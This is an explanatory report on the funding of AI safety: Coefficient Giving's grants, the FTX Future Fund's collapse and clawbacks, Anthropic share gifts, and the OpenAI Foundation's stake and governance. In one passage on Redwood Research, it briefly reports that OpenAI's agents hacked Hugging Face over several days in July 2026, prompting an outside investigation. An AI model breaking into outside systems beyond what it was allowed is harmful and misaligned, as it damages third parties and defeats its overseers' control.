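In August 2026 Coefficient committed $352 million, as much as in all of 2025. Manifund treats the $1 billion expected for 2026 as the budget for all catastrophic risks, but Coefficient counts biosecurity separately, at more than $150 million so far this year. Its AI figures cover technical safety, security and the training of people.

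The outside tally for 2024 is too low. Replacing its figures for Coefficient and the Survival and Flourishing Fund with the funders' own brings philanthropy to about $220 million and Coefficient's share to about three-quarters. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) implies a much smaller share. It puts climate philanthropy, at $9 billion to $15 billion, at about 20 times AI safety philanthropy, which would make the field $450 million to $750 million in 2024 and Coefficient's share between a fifth and two-fifths. But it doesn't list the other funders, and the known ones add up to far less than that, so a share well above half is more likely.

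These are also commitments, which Coefficient counts in full in the year it makes them. Three grants in the 2026 post, to Resolution, Redwood Research and Epoch AI, total almost $300 million, and at least two of them cover several years. The recipients will spend much less than $1 billion in 2026.

Coefficient's statements about its whole budget are hard to reconcile. Berger expects it to give away $2 billion in 2026. According to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*, about half of that is a $1 billion allocation to the charities GiveWell recommends. The other half is not enough to cover over $1 billion for AI as well as spending on biosecurity and farm animals. Either the total will exceed $2 billion or some of the commitments fall outside it.

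### What some of the grants bought

Open Philanthropy first funded AI work in 2015, when it added $1.2 million to Musk's competition. The next year it gave $5.6 million over five years to start the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley under Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, and in 2021 it added $11.4 million. Russell's group studies systems that start out uncertain about what people want and so have a reason to accept correction. AI companies' main training methods mostly came from elsewhere, and the centre has probably mattered more through the people it trained than through its research. Adam Gleave, for example, earned his doctorate there and later co-founded FAR.AI.

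In 2017 Open Philanthropy awarded $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then still a pure nonprofit, and Karnofsky took a seat on the board, which he held until 2021. The $10 million a year was more than the estimate for the whole field's spending in 2017. The grant was meant to influence how a leading laboratory handled safety, but it is doubtful how much influence it had. Helen Toner, a former Open Philanthropy analyst, joined the board in 2021 and was one of the directors who dismissed Sam Altman as CEO in November 2023. Altman returned within a week, and Toner lost her seat. OpenAI does not appear in the list of successes that Coefficient published in 2025.

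Open Philanthropy started the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University in 2019 with $55 million over five years, by far its largest AI grant at the time. The centre collects data on AI investment, semiconductors and government policy, and its staff brief officials. Its first director, Jason Matheny, joined the White House in 2021 and later ran RAND, a much older think tank that Coefficient also funds. Officials read the centre's work and hired its people, which is most of what a funder can hope to see from a think tank. It is much harder to tell whether this made any decision on AI safer.

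The results of training programmes are easier to count. MATS, which pairs new researchers with experienced mentors, takes more than 100 people a year and reports that 80% of its alumni work in AI safety or security. There is no comparison group, and people who apply to MATS already want to work in the field, so not all of the 80% can be credited to the programme. Some alumni work at the frontier developers, which will please donors who want better safety teams inside the companies but may not please those who want the companies to slow down.

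Open Philanthropy's best-documented results come from a call for better tests of AI agents, on which it spent about $25 million. The American and British governments, OpenAI and Anthropic use some of the resulting benchmarks to test whether models can help with cyberattacks or creating pandemics. Cybench, a benchmark that Open Philanthropy funded and Percy Liang's group at Stanford developed, has become a regular part of cybersecurity testing before models are released.

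Coefficient gave Redwood Research, which works on AI control, $36.6 million in November 2025. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, over several days, and OpenAI asked two outside organisations, including Redwood, to investigate. Redwood's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days with two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Grantmakers at Coefficient have since recommended more than $70 million for Redwood over two years. They have also approved $160 million, their largest AI safety grant so far, for Resolution, an alignment research organisation under Geoffrey Irving that is still far too new to judge.

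### Speed, taste and weight

Coefficient says that it "jumpstarted" the field. Its spending makes that plausible, though Musk, Tallinn and Thiel were involved as early or earlier. Open Philanthropy has been fairly open about its worst mistake. It committed about $50 million to technical safety research in 2024, a pace that Berger called too slow in hindsight. He blamed trouble hiring senior people and disappointment with earlier grants, and said the staff had been late to see how much improvements in models were changing the value of such research. He also thought they had been slow to hire someone to work on protecting models from theft.

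When one funder supplies most of the money, its delays also delay the field. Coefficient has said it was glad that the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, a smaller independent fund, was paying for technical work before Coefficient increased its own funding.

Other complaints are about which groups it funds. Holly Elmore, who runs the protest group PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient of serving Anthropic's interests by not funding her organisation, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* Transformer discloses in the article that Coefficient is its main funder. The suspicion is understandable, because Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, but it is hard to test, because a funder that considered protest ineffective would make the same choice. Berger told Smith that Coefficient is definitely not "the Anthropic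 Foundation".

Habryka of Lightcone went much further in the discussion under Berger's *An update from Good Ventures* (2024), writing that the combined portfolio of Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures was quite bad for the world. He added that most readers would disagree. He also blamed Open Philanthropy for the field's dependence on it. He said its staff discouraged him from working on the Survival and Flourishing Fund and on Lightspeed Grants, a programme he had designed for additional donors, and after six months of delay told him they would pay only for his work on the discussion site LessWrong. Another participant thought it natural for Tallinn to fund projects that distributed his money, and did not think that having Open Philanthropy pay would add any independence. Habryka answered that he had asked only for development and running costs, to build something that other donors could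 use. Moskovitz agreed with Habryka that it was unhealthy for the couple to be the sole funder. He regretted the lost time and accepted a good deal of the responsibility.

### When the donors changed their minds

That discussion began with a June 2024 update in which Good Ventures announced that it was leaving a handful of areas that made up less than 5% of its yearly giving and less than 10% of any one programme. It stressed that it had made the decision without Open Philanthropy's staff, that the decision did not reflect the value of the work, and that it was very likely giving up significant opportunities. It did not name the areas, but participants in the discussion worked out that they included wild animals, farmed invertebrates such as shrimp, and digital minds (research on whether AI systems could have experiences that matter morally). On the AI side, some groups linked to the rationalist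 community around LessWrong, including Lightcone, also lost support.

Moskovitz explained his reasons in the discussion, often with exasperation. He said every new area took energy, attention and political influence, which he had less of than money. People also held him responsible for whatever his grantees did. In 2019 Good Ventures had paid for unrelated work by a group that later supported Chesa Boudin, San Francisco's controversial district attorney. People in the city blamed Moskovitz for Boudin, though he had not voted for him. He believed that research on digital minds was valuable, but he worried that it made AI safety look like a fear of conscious machines, and he wanted someone else to fund it. He objected when people said his concerns were only about public relations. He also said that he no longer wanted to be responsible for the rationalist community, even if supporting it did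 more good than harm.

Habryka replied that this was a blacklist of methods and associations and had little to do with priorities. Lightcone worked on AI risk, which was still a priority, but could not get money however good its work was. He argued that people who study AI risk need to be free to reach conclusions that embarrass a donor, and that research on digital minds bore directly on technical and strategic choices, especially in AI control. Moskovitz answered that he had first tried to make finer distinctions between grants and had failed, because he could not predict which ones he would later regret. He did not fully trust Open Philanthropy's judgement either.

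Several people proposed that Good Ventures endow an independent grantmaker and give up control. Moskovitz had suggested this himself, but his staff had persuaded him that critics would still hold him responsible. Habryka thought they probably would, but still wanted the endowment because it would put decisions in other hands. An endowment would have done little for Moskovitz's peace of mind, though it would have protected recipients from later changes in his preferences, much as the sale of Buterin's tokens protects the Future of Life Institute.

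The effect on recipients depended on whether another funder stepped in. Rethink Priorities, a research group, had relied on Good Ventures to fund much of its work on invertebrates and wild animals. According to the forum thread *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures*, the Navigation Fund promised to support its insect research through 2026, while other projects had no secure funding. Open Philanthropy apologised to the affected groups for the surprise. Berger wrote that he and his staff would now be somewhat more constrained in what they could recommend, and Habryka replied that this was a huge shift. The affected grants were a small part of the budget, but staff and recipients had learned that a strong case for a grant might no longer be enough.

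Good Ventures partly reversed itself in October 2025. Berger wrote that it would again consider funding work on digital minds, along with more right-of-centre AI policy work and a few smaller areas, case by case. A day later, Open Philanthropy still gave conservative groups as its example of good projects that might not suit Good Ventures.

Funding plans have also changed in recipients' favour. GiveWell had not expected Coefficient's support to continue past 2025, but then received the $1 billion allocation, which Coefficient calls a one-off surge. A charity that hires more staff in a year of unusually high funding may have to lay people off the next year.

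### A funder for several donors

Berger says Open Philanthropy stayed separate from Good Ventures because it always meant to serve other donors too. But for most of its history it operated as outsourced staff for Good Ventures, according to Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025). Other donors supplied about 15% of the money it raised or directed in 2024. In 2025 they supplied over $200 million out of more than $1 billion, according to Berger's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026).

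Along with the new name, the organisation turned its old programmes into funds that outsiders can join. Coefficient also advises donors who prefer to choose grants themselves, including people it expects to get rich from AI shares. The word "Open" had become less accurate, because the organisation published notes from nearly all its conversations with experts in its early years but stopped doing so as it grew. Each fund now presents its own selection of grants in place of one central database, which makes it harder for outsiders to check totals like the ones in the table above.

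AI safety has gained little from the new donors so far. Most of the roughly $300 million that outside donors had given by late 2025 went to global health, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy. In AI policy, Coefficient mostly encourages other donors to give separately, because a conservative think tank benefits from having conservative funders and a European one from having European funders. By October 2025 it was advising more than 20 people who give significant amounts to AI safety.

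Coefficient Giving tells outside donors that it can typically find them grants two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety grant. This is partly because Good Ventures declines to fund some good projects, and partly because many recipients want less than half of their money from any one source, so an outside dollar can release a second dollar from Good Ventures. That second dollar would otherwise have gone to another grantee, so it adds only the difference in value between the two grants. If a dollar does v times as much good at this recipient as at Good Ventures' marginal one, the outside dollar adds v and the released dollar adds v − 1, for a total of 2v − 1. If the recipient is only as good as the marginal one, v is 1 and the donor gains nothing from the match. For the total to reach five, the recipient has to be three times as good.

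### The Anthropic stake

Moskovitz invested in Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, which Tallinn led. According to an Associated Press article carried by KSL, a spokesperson told the New York Times that Moskovitz and Tuna transferred their stake to a nonprofit in 2025 so they would not profit from it personally. The spokesperson did not name the nonprofit, and the size of the stake is not public.

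After the transfer, the couple will not get richer if Anthropic does well, but they still have a reason to care about its share price, because a higher price presumably gives the nonprofit more to spend on causes they care about. The couple have not disclosed who votes the shares, who decides when to sell them or who chooses the recipients, all of which affect how much this matters. If the recipients include AI safety groups, some of the money for examining Anthropic will rise and fall with the company's value. The size of any tax deduction is also unknown, because Anthropic was still private in 2025 and donors can deduct much more for unlisted shares given to a public charity than to a private foundation.

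## The FTX Future Fund and its collapse

For a little over eight months in 2022, Moskovitz and Tuna had a rival as the field's largest donors. Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, backed a new fund that was ready to give away up to $1 billion in its first year, some of it for AI safety. Then FTX went bankrupt, and much of what it had spent turned out to be its customers' money.

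### Bankman-Fried's fortune

At 20, Bankman-Fried decided to "earn to give", which means making as much money as possible in order to donate it. He worked as a trader, started the trading firm Alameda Research in 2017 and founded FTX in 2019. In January 2022 investors valued FTX at $32 billion. His wealth included hardly any cash and was mostly his share of a private company and cryptocurrency tokens, including FTT, which FTX had created.

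The FTX Foundation launched the Future Fund in February 2022. Most of the money came from Bankman-Fried, and three senior colleagues, Caroline Ellison, Gary Wang and Nishad Singh, also contributed. Nick Beckstead, who had come from Open Philanthropy, ran the fund with Leopold Aschenbrenner, Ketan Ramakrishnan and William MacAskill, a philosopher who co-founded Giving What We Can. At launch they planned to distribute at least $100 million that year and thought they could in principle spend $1 billion. They especially wanted to fund projects that might grow to spend tens or hundreds of millions of dollars a year. AI was one of their many interests, along with pandemics, economic growth and relations between great powers.

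### How the fund gave money away

Four people could not investigate $1 billion of grants themselves, so they spent the year testing ways to get others to find projects.

The Future Fund began with a three-week open call that drew more than 1,700 applications. The fund accepted 69, about 4%. One reader of its June progress report objected that three weeks is very little time to apply for people outside effective altruist circles, especially if they have full-time jobs. The staff thought the call had gone somewhat worse than expected, and they had no plans to repeat it soon.

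The Future Fund's staff were keener on regranting, in which they gave individuals budgets to spend on projects they chose. FTX Future Fund's *Announcing the Future Fund's regranting program* (2022) described a first group of 21 people with budgets from $250,000 to a few million dollars, to use within about six months. By April there were more than 100, some with as little as $100,000, and the fund had set aside over $100 million for them. A regrantor found a project, dealt with the applicant and sent in a recommendation. The staff checked it for possible harm and conflicts of interest, typically within 72 hours, and then arranged payment. The fund paid regrantors according to the quality and volume of their grants.

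The fund did not publish the regrantors' names. This spared them many requests for money, but made it hard for outsiders to see whether regrantors were funding their friends.

By mid-June the fund had made these grants and investments:

| | All grants | All money | AI grants | AI money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regrantors | 168 | $31m | 60 | $11m |
| Open call | 69 | $27m | 15 | $5m |
| Staff's own choices | 25 | $73m | 1 | $5m |
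| Total (rounded) | 262 | $132m | 76 | $20m |

The fund's staff decided where more than half of the money went. In AI, though, regrantors directed more than half of the money, in grants averaging about $180,000. Many of the fund's AI recipients were therefore single researchers or small groups with few reserves, who would struggle if the money stopped.

The staff chose only one AI grant themselves, $5 million for Ought, which was building an AI research assistant. Lionel Levine, a mathematician at Cornell, got $1.5 million for work on alignment theory. The fund's AI safety grants totaled about $32 million by August, according to a count based on its grant database. That was twice what the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave to all causes that year. *FTX, Golden Geese, and the Widow's Mite*, an essay by one of the grantees, puts FTX's philanthropic spending at $190 million, plus $93 million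 for political causes.

### November 2022

On 2 November 2022 the news site CoinDesk reported that Alameda's assets consisted largely of FTT. Customers rushed to withdraw their deposits from FTX, which could not pay them because it had let Alameda use billions of dollars of their money. Bankman-Fried lost about 95% of his wealth, according to Daily Nous' *Cryptocurrency Chaos Affects Academic Grants* (2022).

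The Future Fund's staff, who by then included Avital Balwit, resigned on 10 November. In their resignation letter, Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues wrote that they had fundamental questions about the legitimacy of the business that had paid for their work, and that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of the grants it had committed to. FTX, Alameda and more than 100 affiliated companies filed for bankruptcy the next day. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later, and he is serving a 25-year sentence.

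Some people in the movement had distrusted Bankman-Fried for years. In the discussion under the resignation letter, former colleagues said a group of them had left Alameda together in 2018 after conflicts over his management and appetite for risk. Habryka wrote there that he had warned people about Bankman-Fried's reputation for dishonesty, though nobody he talked to had expected fraud on this scale. Habryka had still taken FTX money for Lightcone because he thought it would come with more freedom and leave more of the other funders' money for everyone else.

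### Why a bankrupt company can demand gifts back

A bankruptcy court collects what a failed company still owns and divides it among its creditors. If the company gave money away shortly before it failed, the creditors get less. The law therefore allows the estate (the company's property, under managers who act for the creditors) to demand some of that money back through a clawback.

If FTX gave a research group $500,000 in May 2022 and the group spent it all on salaries, the estate's claim would depend on several questions.

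1. Did FTX pay within 90 days of the filing? If so, the estate may be able to undo the payment as a "preference", meaning that one creditor got ahead of the others. The May grant is too early. Even a September grant might escape, because a preference has to pay off an existing debt and a spontaneous gift does not. An instalment on a signed multi-year grant looks more like a debt.
2. Did FTX pay within two years of the filing? It did, so the estate can try section 548 of Title 11 of the U.S. Code, which covers fraudulent transfers. State laws sometimes reach further back.
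3. What was FTX's condition or intent? The estate can win by proving that FTX meant to hinder, delay or defraud its creditors. It can also win without proving any bad intent, if FTX received less than "reasonably equivalent value" and was insolvent at the time or in comparable financial trouble. A donor gets nothing of the kind in return for a gift, so in practice the argument is about insolvency.
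4. Did the group give FTX anything of value in good faith? It acted in good faith, but the benefit of its research went to the public. Some people argued that a better reputation for the donor might count as value, without much confidence.
5. Does the exemption for charitable gifts apply? Congress created it in the *Religious Liberty and Charitable Donation Protection Act of 1998*. It protects gifts of up to 15% of the donor's gross annual income, and larger ones that fit the donor's past habits. But the donor must be a human being, and FTX's companies were not. The American Bankruptcy Institute adds that the exemption doesn't cover intentional fraud.

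The estate therefore has a decent case for the whole $500,000, even though the group did nothing wrong and has nothing left. The FTX Foundation apparently never filed for bankruptcy, but this would not have protected the group, because an estate can also try to recover money from people who received it second-hand.

At first it was unclear how often the estate would use these powers. Open Philanthropy's managing counsel wrote in *Thoughts on legal concerns surrounding the FTX situation* (2022) that the estate would probably ask recipients from the last 90 days to return all or part of their money. A reader who had consulted other lawyers understood them to think such claims were very unlikely to apply to the fund's grantees. Most recipients never had to find out whether the claims applied to them. The estate had two years to sue, and a demand letter did not extend that deadline, according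 to *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired*. Recipients were probably safe if the estate had not sued them by November 2024 and they had not signed an agreement extending the deadline.

### Who paid the money back

Effective Ventures, a pair of British and American charities that then housed the Centre for Effective Altruism, 80,000 Hours and Giving What We Can, repaid everything it had received in 2022 from FTX and its foundation. Its *EV updates* put the sum at $26,786,503. According to the Charity Commission's *Charity Inquiry* (2024), the British charity paid $4,246,503, which leaves $22.54 million for the American one.

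The Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, looked into conflicts of interest because two trustees of the British charity were also connected with FTX's philanthropy, one as chief executive of the FTX Foundation and the other as an unpaid adviser to the Future Fund. It found no evidence that they had acted against the charity's interests. But it found that people could not always tell which organisation the two were acting for, and that the charity had not required trustees to disclose possible conflicts until October 2022, a month before the collapse. After the settlement, Effective Ventures decided to turn its projects into independent organisations.

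The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies how to align AI with human interests, had received $1.25 million in FTX funding and spent little of it. In *Funding from FTX* (2022), the centre said the money morally belonged to FTX's customers or creditors, whatever the law required. It later returned the money, minus legal and administrative costs. The centre acknowledged that the decision was easy because it had other willing donors.

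Lightcone was in a much worse position. The estate's complaint listed six transfers between March and October 2022 and claimed about $5 million, including roughly $4 million in grants. By early 2023 Lightcone had spent everything and was in debt. Habryka asked both of its main funders for money to return to creditors. Open Philanthropy refused, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave barely enough to cover existing debts. Lightcone offered the estate a large part of its remaining assets, but the estate rejected the offer without making a counter-offer and sued.

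Habryka thinks bankruptcy law treats charities badly and wishes the 1998 exemption had covered foundations and companies. Another participant in the discussion replied that this wouldn't have helped, because the exemption doesn't cover intentional fraud, and that a charity at least gets some of its work done with the money, whereas the victims get nothing. This is a strong argument about fairness, but a nonprofit that has already spent the money would still have to raise it again to repay it.

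During Bankman-Fried's trial, Nover reported in *Hard Numbers* that the FTX estate was looking into recovering $6.5 million from the Center for AI Safety. Outside AI, Fortune (2023) reported that Stanford University had promised to return its FTX gifts, which totaled about $5.5 million according to a lawsuit. The grantee who wrote the essay on golden geese had received $33,000 and still had a fifth of it. She spent months writing to the estate to offer the remainder back, got no reply, and planned to give it to Feeding America, a hunger charity.

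### Unpaid promises

Recipients who had already spent their grants worried about clawbacks, while those still waiting for money had to find another way to cover their living expenses. The same essay mentions a woman who had quit her job and moved to another country on the assumption that FTX money would keep coming. A grantee with a binding agreement could file a claim as an unsecured creditor, but would then have to wait years, behind or alongside defrauded customers.

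Open Philanthropy did most to fill the gap. It invited applications from people who had lost FTX funding, and its lawyers helped grantees find legal advice. It also gave the Alignment Research Center $1.25 million over two years, the same amount as the FTX grant, without saying whether this was a replacement. But it could not replace all the lost funding. It paused most new commitments to long-term causes for a while and raised its standard for funding them, so the collapse also hurt applicants who had never asked FTX for money.

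The collapse also came at a bad time. By early November 2022, shares of Meta, Facebook's parent company and the source of Moskovitz's fortune, had fallen about three-quarters from their peak. So had ether, the cryptocurrency to which Tallinn had tied his giving.

### What became of the Anthropic shares

FTX's largest payment to an AI organisation was a $500 million investment in Anthropic in the spring of 2022, nearly four times what the Future Fund had granted to all causes by June that year. It bought about 13.6% of the company. Anthropic then kept issuing shares to new investors and staff, so by early 2024 the same shares made up about 7.8%.

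The FTX estate sold its Anthropic shares in 2024 at $30 each, about 29.5 million in March for $884 million and the other 15 million in June for $452 million. The largest buyer was a company linked to Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi state fund. The estate received $1.34 billion in total, 2.7 times what FTX had paid.

Anthropic split its shares ten for one in September 2026. The 44.5 million shares would now be 445 million, and the estate's price of $30 a share corresponds to $3. Protos (2026) lists the prices of Anthropic's later funding rounds on the same basis.

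| | Price per share | Value of 445 million shares |
|---|---|---|
| Estate's sales, 2024 | $3.00 | $1.3bn |
| March 2025 | $5.61 | $2.5bn |
| September 2025 | $14.10 | $6.3bn |
| February 2026 | $25.91 | $11.5bn |
| May 2026 | $58.90 | $26.2bn |
| Listing, November 2026 | $83.00 | $36.9bn |

The calculation assumes that each of the estate's shares would have become one ordinary share before the split, and that there was no other split. Protos counts 16.9 billion shares, of which 445 million is about 2.6%. Taking 13.6% of the whole company at the listing price ignores dilution and gives $190 billion, about five times too much.

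The estate could hardly have waited to sell, because it owed money to customers. The $30 share price was also close to what other investors were paying. The court approved a repayment plan worth some $16 billion (Wittenberg 2025, *FTX's Billion-Dollar Lawsuits Linger As Creditors Regain Cash*). Customers were due to get back about 120% of their claims, but the claims were valued at November 2022 cryptocurrency prices, and bitcoin had risen roughly sixfold by 2025. Bankman-Fried's lawyers argued at his sentencing that customers would be repaid. The judge rejected the argument, comparing him to a thief who gambles stolen money in Las Vegas and wins.

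### How far Anthropic's money resembles FTX's

People in AI safety often bring up FTX when they discuss the money expected from Anthropic's founders and staff, and the two cases are similar in several ways. Much of the field's expected income again depends on one young company, as do Tallinn's fortune and the stake that Moskovitz and Tuna gave away. Most of the wealth is again on paper, and organisations are again tempted to make plans before the money arrives.

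The obvious difference from FTX is fraud. Anthropic's staff got their shares as pay, and no depositor has a claim to them, which also makes a clawback much less likely. Section 548 applies to the donor's condition at the time of the gift, so if an employee gives shares away while solvent, a price collapse a year later does not put the charity at risk. The 1998 exemption can also cover these gifts, because the donor is a person giving a financial instrument. It would not cover shares given by the company, but a bankruptcy estate would still have to show that Anthropic was insolvent, close to insolvency or acting fraudulently when it gave them.

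Some of the gifts are also complete. Anthropic employees transferred shares to charity in August 2026, and the company matched them with shares that it valued at about $2 billion. Most of the Future Fund's budget, by contrast, was only an intention to spend Bankman-Fried's future wealth. Anthropic shares that their owners have promised but not yet transferred are likewise only intended gifts.

Anthropic's stock market listing only partly protects charities from a similar collapse. Anthropic has to publish audited accounts, and shareholders will be able to sell on any trading day once their lock-ups end, neither of which was true of FTX. But professional investors had valued FTX at $32 billion ten months before it failed, and a public share price can also fall quickly, as Anthropic's did in its first week. Charities could lose their funding as they did in 2022 even without a crime. If AI shares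 fell as far as Meta's did, a charity that had hired people expecting money from unsold shares would have to let them go, much like one that had counted on the Future Fund.

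## The OpenAI Foundation's stake in OpenAI

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, owns the largest block of AI company shares held by any charity. It got these shares by starting OpenAI, not through a donation. It let investors buy into the company, and in 2025 it exchanged its remaining claims for a fixed stake.

### From donations to shares

When Musk, Altman and others announced OpenAI in December 2015, they said its backers had committed $1 billion. Donations came to only a little over $130 million. Musk gave less than $45 million of that by OpenAI's count, and Open Philanthropy gave $30 million, almost a quarter of the total. OpenAI says Musk had suggested announcing $1 billion and promised to cover whatever the others did not give. He left the board in early 2018, after the other founders refused him control of a planned for-profit version, and his regular payments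 stopped. The $1 billion seems to have been a statement of intent, and the nonprofit had no obvious way to collect the rest.

Training large models soon cost more than donors would give. In 2019 the nonprofit set up a for-profit subsidiary that could take money from investors and pay staff in equity, and Microsoft invested $1 billion that summer. The subsidiary capped investors' returns, with the first investors limited to 100 times their money. Everything above the caps belonged to the nonprofit, whose board still governed the whole organisation.

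Most of the work moved to the subsidiary. The nonprofit's expenses fell from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019, according to WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026). In 2024 it received $4,433 in contributions and gave away $7.6 million. About a quarter of that appears to have gone to AI safety, based on the two grants reported in Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026), which were $1 million to the large developers' research fund and $950,000 to the University of California, Berkeley. In the nonprofit's tax return for that year, OpenAI also mentions earlier work such as a study of basic income.

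By the end of 2024 OpenAI wanted to drop the caps and free the company from the nonprofit's control. In February 2025 a group led by Musk offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets, and the board refused. According to press reports listed by Charity Navigator, a site that rates charities, California was investigating the plan by January 2025, former employees asked the attorneys general to block it in April, and OpenAI gave up on ending nonprofit control in May.

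In October 2025, OpenAI restructured its business as a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. The restructuring removed the profit caps and gave all the owners ordinary shares. The foundation got about 26%, then worth $130 billion, and Microsoft got about 27%. The foundation also received a warrant, which entitles it to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold in 15 years. OpenAI was worth $500 billion at the time, so a tenfold rise would value it at about $5 trillion, or more if it issues new shares in the meantime.

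### What the attorneys general required

OpenAI is a Delaware corporation with its headquarters in California, and the attorneys general of both states supervise charitable assets. Either could have gone to court to stop the deal. In exchange for not opposing it, they obtained several commitments:

- The foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them.
- On questions of safety and security, the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission and ignore the shareholders' financial interests.
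- The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the foundation and can halt the release of a model.
- Within a year, at least two of the foundation's directors, including the committee's chair, must have no vote on the company's board.
- OpenAI must tell the attorneys general in advance about major changes to its governance, and it stays in California.

For most of the first year, the only director who met the fourth condition was Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon who chairs the committee. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center and later worked on AI testing for the US government. He also joined the committee, and like Kolter he attends the company's board meetings as an observer.

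The rule about ignoring shareholders matters because the foundation is itself one of the largest shareholders. If the committee delayed a model and OpenAI lost a tenth of its value, the foundation would lose around $20 billion, at least ten times what all funders together are likely to give to AI safety in 2026. The directors are supposed to disregard that loss, but the committee meets in private, so outsiders can hardly tell whether they do.

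### What the stake is worth and what it could pay out

Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), citing a New York Times report, gives figures from the foundation's latest tax filing. On 31 December 2025, the foundation held $140.2 billion in equity and rights to another $26.8 billion in shares, presumably the warrant. Together, these holdings are worth more than the assets of Harvard or the Gates Foundation. The foundation had started the year with about $14 million.

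OpenAI's value has risen since. The funding round it closed in March 2026 valued it at $852 billion, including $122 billion of new money for which it issued new shares. Next Wave Wire's *OpenAI’s $250 Million Jobs Push Arrives* (2026) gives the value before the new money as $730 billion. A 26% stake would be worth $222 billion at the new valuation, but unless the foundation bought some of the new shares, its stake shrank to about 22% (26% × 730/852).

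| | 26% of $852bn | 22.3% of $852bn |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the stake | $222bn | $190bn |
| 5% payout | $11.1bn a year | $9.5bn a year |
| 10% payout | $22.2bn a year | $19.0bn a year |

Even the smallest of these payouts is five to ten times what the AI safety field expects from all its funders in 2026. The stake is also a large part of Ransohoff's total for the third wave.

No law requires the foundation to pay out anything like this. The 5% rule applies to private foundations, and Aprill explains in *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?* that the OpenAI Foundation still qualifies as a public charity despite its new name. If the tax authorities reclassified it as a private foundation, it might have to sell part of its stake as well as give more away, because a private foundation may generally own no more than 20% of a company's voting shares.

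A 5% payout would also require cash, and the foundation's wealth is almost entirely shares in one private company. It would have to sell roughly 1.1% of OpenAI every year. A stock market listing would make that much easier, since investors in a large listed company could probably absorb such sales without a big fall in the price. In May 2026 OpenAI was aiming to list as early as September. It filed confidentially in June but left the date open, and in late October Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026) described it as still laying the groundwork for a listing. Until OpenAI lists, the foundation can raise large sums only by selling shares privately, borrowing or getting money from the company.

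### The $25 billion commitment

At the restructuring, the foundation committed $25 billion, with no deadline, to curing diseases and to "AI resilience", its name for preparing society for the risks of AI. In March 2026 the foundation's chair, Taylor, said in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* that it expected to invest at least $1 billion over the next year. That sum also covers jobs and community programmes, which are not part of the $25 billion, so at $1 billion a year the commitment would take more than 25 years to fulfil, but it would take less than three if the foundation paid out 5% of its assets each year.

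The first year's target does seem to be within reach. The foundation approved $1 billion in grants in the eight months before December 2026 and had paid out several hundred million dollars of it, according to TMTPost's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构*. Its main announcements so far add up to about $540 million for 2026:

| Programme | Amount | AI safety in the sense used here? |
|---|---|---|
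| Community nonprofits | $40.5m in 2025, $59.5m in 2026 | No |
| Life sciences and curing diseases | $100m | No |
| Jobs and the economy | $250m | No |
| AI resilience | over $130m | Partly |

Later announcements, on topics like health data and forecasts for small farmers, probably account for some of the rest. The community grants are the best documented. In the latest round, described in *Supporting Communities* (OpenAI Foundation, 2026), the foundation gave $50 million to 163 American nonprofits that help people with needs such as housing and disability benefits, run arts programmes or report local news.

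Wojciech Zaremba, who co-founded OpenAI and spent more than a decade there, runs AI resilience at the OpenAI Foundation. Sources' *OpenAI's quiet co-founder steps out* reports that he has been using a memoir of the campaign against smallpox as a guidebook. Jacob Trefethen, who directed more than $500 million of science and health grants at Coefficient Giving, runs the life sciences programme. The foundation began looking for an executive director in March and had not named one by late June. In August it was hiring for more than 20 positions, and it has advertised for a programme officer to make grants in AI model safety.

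In June, Zaremba wrote in *Resilience in the age of AI* that the foundation was finalising more than $130 million in grants for work on biological threats, cybersecurity, AI model safety and the effects of AI on young people. He said OpenAI's early team had thought the benefits of AI depended mainly on solving the technical problem of alignment, but he now saw alignment as only one part of the task.

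Model safety, which includes independent testing of models and research on keeping them under human control, is clearly AI safety. Research on how chatbots affect children's learning and friendships mostly falls outside it. Biosecurity and cybersecurity are harder to classify. Work to stop someone from using an AI model to design a pathogen counts as AI safety, but the foundation also wants to fund protective equipment and indoor air cleaning, which would help against any pandemic, and Coefficient Giving budgets for biosecurity separately. Much of the cybersecurity money will likewise go to organisations that need better defences.

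The foundation has not said how the $130 million divides among the four areas. An equal split would put about $33 million into model safety, less than Coefficient gave Redwood Research in a single grant in 2025. Manifund's forecast that the foundation would give $250 million to AI safety in 2026 therefore looks too high, unless the forecast counts everything under resilience and the programme has nearly doubled since June. OpenAI itself also gives money to outside researchers. It contributed £5.6 million to the Alignment Project, according to AISI, the British institute that runs it, and the money appears to have come from the company rather than the foundation.

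### Overlapping boards and spending that suits the company

Most of the foundation's directors also govern the company. Inside Philanthropy's *12 People to Know at the OpenAI Foundation* (2026) listed eight directors in June, and all but Kolter had a vote on the company's board. Counting Christiano, seven of the foundation's nine directors have one. One of the seven is Altman, the company's chief executive. If the foundation considered replacing the company's directors, most of its own directors would be judging themselves.

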